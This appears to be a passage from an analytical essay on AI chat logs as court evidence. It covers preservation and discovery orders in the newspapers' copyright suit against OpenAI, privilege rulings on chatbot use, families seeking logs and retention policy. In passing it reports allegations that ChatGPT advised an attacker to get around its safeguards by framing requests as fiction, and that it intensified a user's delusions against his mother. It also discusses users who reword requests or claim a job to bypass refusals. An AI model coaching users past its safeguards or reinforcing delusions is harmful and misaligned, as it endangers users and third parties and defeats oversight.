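Deleting a chat is very weak evidence of infringement, because people have many ordinary reasons for not wanting a company to keep a conversation about their health or marriage. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) reports that the company received 751,976 requests to delete personal data in 2024. The judge still had to consider whether some relevant evidence might be permanently lost, and he could do that without finding that most people who deleted chats had something to hide.

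Ars Technica's *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users* reports that a user named Hunt asked the court to cancel the order and failed. The order required OpenAI to store the chats but not to read them, so "surveillance" overstates it. But users could no longer rely on a deleted conversation being gone. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the order could also become a precedent for other lawsuits.

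OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in September 2025, though it had to keep those it had already saved. On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the other side's lawyers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs. According to the National Law Review, she considered users' privacy adequately protected because the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove names and other identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the lawyers could do with the logs.

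Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes OpenAI's objection that no court would make Google hand over "millions of irrelevant Gmail messages". The newspapers replied that their lawyers and experts had worked under the confidentiality rules for two years without giving OpenAI cause for concern. In January 2026, Stein upheld Wang's order. According to the law firm Jones Walker, he ruled that the case differed from one OpenAI had cited about wiretapped phone calls, because ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company.

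That distinction gives users little reassurance, since they can't use ChatGPT without submitting something to it. Wang's better answer to the Gmail comparison was that even logs without newspaper text could matter to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. To find out how often ChatGPT reproduces articles, the parties also need to see conversations in which it didn't. A sample limited to conversations containing copied articles would have had the same weakness as the Times's 100 examples.

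Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the people whose chats were in the sample, and that removing names might not keep them anonymous. The second objection is serious, because a woman who mentions her job, her small town and her son's rare illness in one conversation may be easy to identify without her name. Users whose chats contain such details rely mainly on the lawyers to obey the protective order.

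In March 2026, Wang told the parties to agree on how to de-identify further logs, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). In July, the news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted conversation logs.

### Are chats about a legal problem privileged?

A person accused of a bypass might ask a chatbot for legal advice and reveal more in that conversation than in the original one. Two US doctrines could keep the later conversation from the other side. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

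Bradley Heppner, a defendant in a federal fraud case in New York, used Claude to prepare material about his defence, and agents found it when they searched his home. On 10 February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected the material, and he gave written reasons a week later. Claude isn't a lawyer, and NAAG (2026), the association of US state attorneys general, notes that the terms Heppner had accepted allowed Anthropic to disclose his data in "claims, disputes, or litigation". He had also used Claude on his own initiative. If his lawyers had asked him to use it, he could have argued that Claude was assisting them, as an accountant or interpreter might.

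On the same day, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan reached a different result, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026). Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment discrimination suit and had used ChatGPT to help draft her filings. Patti held that her queries and the replies were protected work product. In June, a New York state judge also blocked a subpoena for someone's ChatGPT records because they were legal research for a lawsuit, The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reports.

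The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Warner was her own lawyer, whereas Heppner had lawyers who hadn't asked for the material. Sharing a document with an outsider usually ends attorney-client privilege, but it ends work-product protection only if it makes the opponent likely to get the document. Judges could still disagree about a case between these two, such as a defendant who has a lawyer but does her own research.

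These doctrines would rarely cover the conversation in which a bypass took place, because that conversation normally happens before anyone expects a lawsuit. Suppose the newspaper threatens to sue Dana, and she then asks another chatbot whether it was unlawful to say she was the editor. If she represents herself, she can cite Patti's ruling to keep the second conversation private, but the newspaper could still obtain the crossword chat.

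### Families and defendants who need the logs

The person who wants the logs is sometimes in a dispute with the company that holds them. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). Some of the chats were available because Soelberg had posted them online.

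The family accuses OpenAI of hiding the rest of the logs to protect itself. OpenAI declined to respond to the accusation or explain why it hadn't shared them, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, summarising a report by Ars Technica.

OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason to withhold Soelberg's chats from the estate of the woman he killed. If the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, the company can't simply hand them over. According to veda.ng, a Massachusetts court ruled in 2017 that the act allows but does not require a provider to release a dead user's emails to representatives who can lawfully consent. The GDPR doesn't help much either, because it doesn't cover the data of the dead. Still, OpenAI argued in the Raine case that only a "full reading" of the chats would give a fair picture. That argument applies just as well to the Soelberg chats, whichever side they favour.

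The Tumbler Ridge order concerned public access, and the families largely won. Corley rejected a "blanket" sealing request, partly because much of the material was already in the press. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the police investigation, but Corley noted that the police hadn't asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She ordered the release of the logs on 8 December 2026, with narrow redactions, including of advice on weapons and explosives.

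Those logs could help show who was responsible for a bypass. The magazine Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised the attacker to get around its safeguards by presenting her scenarios as fictional. The Raine family makes a similar allegation. If the report is accurate, someone who read only the later prompts would wrongly conclude that she had thought of the pretext herself.

Defendants in criminal cases can usually get their own chats, but they may also need somebody else's, which are harder to get. In 2024, OpenAI received more than 1.6 million requests from users for their own data, refused 534, and took less than 72 hours on average to respond. But suppose prosecutors charge Dana, and her brother has admitted to another chatbot that he was the one using the tablet. The police could get his conversation with a warrant, but Dana's lawyer can't get one, and courts have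 usually held that the Stored Communications Act stops providers from giving the defence a user's messages in response to a subpoena. The District of Columbia's highest court reached that conclusion about Facebook in 2019.

Prosecutors have to give the defence any favourable evidence they hold, but this doesn't help if the police never looked at the brother's account. The police can also have a provider preserve data by requesting it. The defence would generally need a court order, and the conversation might be gone by the time it got one.

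If more judges doubt that the act covers chatbots, defendants may gain access to such evidence, but so would anyone with a civil subpoena. Congress could adopt a narrower solution and let a judge order disclosure to the defence after reading the disputed chats privately. A judge could also require that both sides receive the filter results, the system prompt and a description of the search whenever a provider gives prosecutors a transcript.

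### What longer retention would gain and cost

Longer retention would help in some cases. A provider that kept logs for six months could still produce the chat that a colleague reports on day 45, and could see that an attacker had split a task over ten weeks. It could also clear innocent people, such as the thriller writer, whose harmless drafts would still be on file.

Keeping chat logs mostly reduces the privacy of people who will never be part of an investigation. If traffic is steady, a provider that keeps chats for a year instead of 30 days has about 12 times as many that could be stolen or demanded by a court. Government requests reached the text of 84 accounts in half a year, while one copyright lawsuit reached 20 million conversations. The privacy risk therefore comes from civil lawsuits as well as the police.

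A user's private chats can also be exposed without affecting the case. When a teenager sued several social media companies, the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including the question about his father's remark. TechSpot reports that a partner at the law firm Morgan & Morgan said the messages did not affect the outcome.

Keeping only flagged chats for longer would protect most users' privacy, but if the flags were as unreliable as the imaginary detector's, most of the archive would be innocent people's most alarming conversations. A provider could reduce this problem by having a person promptly review each flagged chat and deleting those flagged by mistake. It could keep some of the surrounding conversations with the remaining chats for context. It could also tell users when their chats are flagged so that they can save their own copies, though this would warn a real attacker.

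Limits on staff access address another risk. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in a different privacy case, OpenAI argued that the user had agreed to terms saying it might disclose prompts to third parties. Even if that argument succeeds in court, many users will not have read those terms.

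A provider could require reviewers to give a reason before opening a conversation, and record each access in a log the reviewers can't edit. The access log would deter people from reading chats out of curiosity and help prove that nobody had tampered with them. It would not prevent disclosure under a valid warrant or discovery order.

Some questions don't require anyone to read individual chats. Anthropic's Clio, which the company introduced in December 2024, studies how people use Claude in roughly these steps:

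1. Claude summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. Claude writes a short description of each group, again leaving out private information.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few users, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private details.
5. Staff see the descriptions instead of the conversations.

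Anthropic has also used Clio to find networks of accounts producing spam. To do this, authorised staff must be able to trace a group of conversations back to the accounts behind it, so users' privacy depends partly on who has that access. Clio also relies on a model to recognise private details, and the model may miss some.

Clio can't establish whether Dana lied, and if nobody else had tried the same trick, it would probably discard her conversation. A similar system could still help in judging cases like hers by estimating how often users reword a request after a refusal, or suddenly mention a job that would entitle them to the answer. Most users who get a refusal are probably not trying to bypass anything, so these rates would be close to the rates among innocent users. An expert could then give a court a measured figure for one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. The other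 is the probability that someone who does mean to bypass a safeguard would act this way, and it would still have to come from cases in which investigators know what the user intended.
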